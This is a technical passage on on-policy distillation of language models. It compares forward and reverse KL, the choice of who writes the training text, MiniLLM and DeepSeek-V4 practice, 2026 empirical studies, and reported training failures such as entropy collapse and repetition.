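Forward and reverse KL are both zero if the student matches the teacher and positive otherwise. Forward KL is large if the student gives little probability to a token the teacher often chooses, while reverse KL is large if the student often chooses a token the teacher would almost never choose. Minimising forward KL is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student.

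Suppose that actions are numbers and that the teacher's distribution has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The student can produce only one bell curve, with any centre and width. Forward KL is lowest when the student has the teacher's mean and variance, which puts its centre at 0 and its standard deviation at √10, or about 3.2. Reverse KL is lowest when the student's curve almost exactly matches one of the teacher's peaks.

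| Student's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chance of an action between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

The teacher chooses an action between −1 and 1 only 2% of the time. If those actions are bad, the student trained with forward KL chooses badly a quarter of the time. The student trained with reverse KL avoids them but omits half of the teacher's behavior.

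Agarwal and colleagues use a picture like this to explain the difference, but Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, consider it an imperfect model of language. A language model can easily give two tokens a probability of one half each. A small model has trouble fitting all states at once, because it uses the same weights for every state and cannot distinguish them all.

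Suppose the student cannot distinguish two equally common states. In one, the teacher gives "left" a probability of 0.9, "right" 0.001 and "wait" 0.099. In the other, the probabilities of "left" and "right" are swapped. Minimising forward KL gives the plain average, which is 0.45 for "left", 0.45 for "right" and 0.10 for "wait". Minimising reverse KL gives the geometric average, which is the square root of the product of each token's two probabilities, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. This gives 0.19 for "left", 0.19 for "right" and 0.62 for "wait". Reverse KL here favours the one token that is reasonably likely in both states, and doesn't settle on either of the teacher's peaks.

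Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward KL always makes a fully trained student less certain than its teacher, on average over the training texts. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the forward KL that remains after training. In the example, that is 0.33 + 0.62 = 0.95. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, but it had the opposite effect in Zucchet and Linderman's small artificial model when the student had too many states to learn. In the example, the student's entropy under reverse KL is 0.92, which is also higher than the teacher's 0.33.

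They also show that the two divergences have nearly the same gradient when the student is already close to the teacher, so the choice between them matters mainly when the student cannot match the teacher or starts far from it.

### Whose text and which divergence

A designer must choose which of the two models generates the training texts and how to compare the models at each token. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that these choices are separate and give four combinations.

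| Who writes the text | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning, with full probabilities as labels | Similar to reinforcement learning from fixed recordings |
| Student | Similar to DAgger | The usual form of on-policy distillation |

Researchers often merge the choice of KL direction with the choice of whose texts to train on, because deriving the loss from whole texts determines both. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts is therefore the sum of the forward KLs at each token, averaged over texts sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL over whole texts is likewise the sum of the reverse KLs at each token, averaged over texts sampled from the student. But the forward KL at each token is also well defined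 on the student's texts, and Agarwal and colleagues used it that way in several of their experiments.

### The training loop

On-policy distillation usually starts from a student that can already write passable answers, since the teacher's probabilities are of little use on gibberish. It then repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Let the student write an answer to each, drawing every token from its own probabilities.
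3. Run the teacher over these answers to get its next-token probabilities at each position.
4. Compute the divergence between teacher and student at each position, and average.
5. Change the student's weights slightly to lower this average, then write new answers.

DAgger retrains on all the data it has collected, whereas this training loop discards the student's old answers, which makes it closer to online gradient descent. Having the student generate answers during training roughly doubled the computation in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

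Computing the full divergence at every position takes a lot of memory, because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A variant that uses less memory uses only the token the student sampled and treats ln π* − ln π as a reward. If the student gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. This estimate of the reverse KL gradient is correct on average but noisy.

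### Ignoring or following the effect on later text

The loop treats the sampled answers as fixed when it updates the weights, as a DAgger round does with the states. The update therefore ignores how changing one token would alter the text that follows, so training moves toward a stable policy that may not be optimal. Agarwal and colleagues hold the answers fixed because this keeps training stable and requires little compute.

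Suppose each answer begins with a choice between a short method and a long one, and the teacher picks the short method with probability 0.9. The student can carry out the long method exactly as the teacher does. If it starts on the short method, the rest of its answer has a reverse KL of 3, whatever its weights. When the student picks the short method with probability p, the reverse KL of the whole answer is

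3p + p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1).

With the answers held fixed, training can improve only the first choice, so the student copies the teacher and ends at p = 0.9, where the total is 2.7. The total is lowest at p ≈ 0.31, where it is 1.93, so a student trained on the full formula would mostly choose the method it can carry out.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also follows the gradient through the sampling. It gives each token a reward equal to the sum of ln π* − ln π from that token to the end of the text, so the choice of the short method is also penalised for the problems it causes later. These sums are noisy. With them, small students also came to produce repetitive phrases to which the teacher gave high probability, and the sums favoured short texts so strongly that some students wrote nothing. *MiniLLM* therefore computes the current token's contribution exactly, samples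 from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, and divides the later rewards by the length of the remaining text. These changes made training workable, but the result is no longer the exact gradient of the original objective.

The name "policy gradient" can be confusing here because the method accounts for a token's effect on later text only if it also counts later rewards. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the software library verl offers both direct differentiation and a policy-gradient option. Zhao and colleagues show that a policy gradient whose reward covers only the current token has the same average as direct differentiation of that token's reverse KL.

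Both 2023 methods outperformed the alternatives of their time. Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Their students improved over the starting point 2.1 times as much as with ordinary distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The best divergence varied by task. MiniLLM used a 13-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. When GPT-4 graded responses to one set of instructions, the student scored 76.4, compared with 73.7 for ordinary distillation and 79.0 for the teacher.

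### How laboratories use it

By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for different domains, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into a single model. That model generates its own texts and is trained on them to reduce its reverse KL divergence from several teachers. The purpose of distillation here is to combine several experts, whereas the 2023 work aimed to transfer one expert's abilities to a smaller model.

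DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary. It rejected a reward based on single tokens, which takes less compute, because the noisy gradients often made training unstable. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation.

### When the student could copy its teacher

As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation added nothing to fine-tuning on the expert's answers when student and expert had the same architecture. They tested this on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), GSM8K (school word problems) and DeepScaleR (harder mathematics problems).

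The same pattern held for two side effects that researchers often blame on fine-tuning. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training, both methods came close to the expert. Training on GSM8K lowered both methods' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most half a point. Fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model, lowered the MMLU score by more than 2 points. Fine-tuning therefore need not cause much forgetting, though the answers in this comparison differ in content as well as in whether the student can copy the model that wrote them.

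### Separating the choices in misspecified problems

Three studies from 2026 varied the source of the text and the divergence independently. All three used a student much smaller than its teacher.

Zhao and colleagues trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using teachers with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on its own outputs raised the student's average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and by 3.55 points when training texts could run to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL. In long texts, however, reverse KL drove the student's entropy almost to zero, and answers often grew until they reached the length limit.

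Low entropy also hurt later reinforcement learning, which needs the model to try different answers. In one case, the student trained with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to 36% on a set of mathematics problems during reinforcement learning, while its counterpart trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%. Lengthening the training texts only while entropy stayed high produced accuracy 3.6 points higher than training at full length throughout, with answers about a third as long.

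In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found no consistent benefit from training the student on its own text in medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL reached 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The learning rate also determined how much the student forgot.

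They attribute the difference to how strongly each divergence pushes on a token's score. Forward KL pushes by the difference between the two models' probabilities, which is never more than 1. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability. Suppose there are two tokens, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5 while the student gives one of them 0.001. Forward KL pushes that token up with a strength of 0.499, and reverse KL with only 0.007. But reverse KL can push down without limit on a token that has a high probability under the student and a near-zero probability under the teacher. Reverse KL therefore depends more on which texts the student is trained on.

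The two studies can both be right. Piskorz and colleagues' teachers wrote answers of only about 100 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. When they used mathematics problems with answers of about 600 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best result, though they ran each setting only once. Their learning rates were also at least 20 times those of Zhao and colleagues, which may be why reverse KL looked so much less reliable.

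Piskorz and colleagues found a clear benefit on harder problems. They trained students on Countdown problems with three numbers and tested them on problems with four. Students that had learned from their own outputs did 10–15% better than those that had not, whichever divergence they used. That advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students in three of the four combinations switched almost entirely to Spanish, but the student that learned from its own text through reverse KL mostly kept writing in English. The researchers suggest that the teacher still assigns high probability to English after an English beginning, so the student can match the teacher without using Spanish.

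Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence on entropy from the effect of who wrote the training text. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, whether or not the student wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the choice of divergence changed it. The loss of variety that researchers associate with on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL.

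### Why a distant teacher can still help

A student can perform nearly as well as its teacher even if it writes differently. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each to competition mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 5.5 points, but the frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points. The researchers also sorted the answers by length into bins of 5,000 tokens, and found that 30% of the student's answers would have to move to another bin to match the teacher's length distribution.

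Length and wording account for only part of the difference between the two models, so the full distance between them is at least 30%. Any upper bound on the score gap based on that distance must be at least 30 points, more than five times the actual gap.

The student's limits determine whether the remaining differences matter, as the previous section's two classes of bell curves showed. The KL divergence explains why their results differed. For bell curves of equal width, this divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The expert's centre is (−2, 2), and an action succeeds if its second coordinate is at least 0.

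- If the student's centre must be (0, y), the divergence is 2 + (y − 2)²/2. The mismatch in the first coordinate adds 2 for every member of the class and affects no comparison. Training picks y = 2, which succeeds 97.7% of the time.
- If the student's centre must be (m, m), the divergence is m² + 4. Training picks m = 0, which succeeds half the time, because the better choice of m = 2 has a divergence of 8 instead of 4.

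Misspecification–reward alignment, Zhang and colleagues' condition on the training score from the previous section, covers both cases. It splits the score into α times the reward plus a remainder, and limits how much the remainder can favour a worse policy. In the class with centres (0, y), the teacher's preference about the first coordinate is part of the remainder, but no student can act on it. In the class with centres (m, m), the same preference moves the student away from success.

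The resulting bound on the lost reward was (ε + δ)/α, where ε is the allowed gap in training score and δ is the limit on the remainder. α can be any positive number, so one can search for the value that makes the bound tightest. As α grows, the bound approaches the largest reward gap among all policies with a nearly optimal training score. The condition therefore describes precisely when distillation works, but checking it requires knowing the rewards.

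Zhang and colleagues tested the condition with two 7-billion-parameter teachers and the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. On-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's score on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. They estimated the bound from 162 versions of the student saved during training, with 600 answers from each. The estimate was lower for the Skywork teacher at every value of ε. The estimates used rewards from the training runs they were meant to explain, so they do not show that the condition could have identified the better teacher before training.

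*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a comparison in which the most capable teacher gave the worst guidance. Distillation was more likely to succeed when the teacher's probabilities separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. This fits the alignment condition, since a score that doesn't distinguish the two carries little information about the reward.

A token's value is the chance of still reaching a correct answer after choosing it, which is different from the probability the teacher gives that token. Viano and colleagues prove that their value-based algorithm, OVI, can learn step-by-step reasoning by updating one token at a time. An earlier method had to search over complete answers, which takes exponentially more computation. OVI's use for language models is still theoretical.

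### Reported failures

A student can match its teacher closely while producing bad text. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that begin to repeat themselves. Given a repetitive text, the teacher also assigns high probability to more repetition, so the divergence between student and teacher is close to zero even though the answer is useless. A car that has driven off a cliff is a similar case, because the expert is easiest to imitate after the damage has occurred.

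*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that gaps between the teacher's and student's probabilities are more extreme late in long student texts, which makes the teacher's signal noisier. It also reports that differences in how the two models divide words into tokens can cause correct text to be penalised. As a remedy, it proposes comparing the models over the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of on the single token the student wrote.

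Training can also stall early. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) examines runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while the student still differed substantially from the teacher. A high final loss therefore does not prove that the student's class lacks a better policy. One possible cause of the stall is that reverse KL gives only a weak gradient on tokens the student rarely generates.

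When the teacher is a version of the student with extra information, errors can feed back into the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman found that the extra information narrows the teacher's output distribution, and training with reverse KL then makes the student's even narrower. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the next teacher starts from this narrower distribution, and entropy can collapse. Updating the teacher slowly or using a divergence closer to forward KL prevented the collapse in their chemistry experiments.

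*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) studies a 1.7-billion-parameter student whose training suffered because it ended its answers with a different end-of-text token from its teacher's. To test whether any persistent disagreement would do the same, the experimenters fixed the end token and then heavily penalised an ordinary token whenever the student wrote it. The student switched to other tokens that the teacher also accepted. A mismatch did lasting harm only when the teacher put nearly all its probability on a token that the answer needed and the student could not produce.
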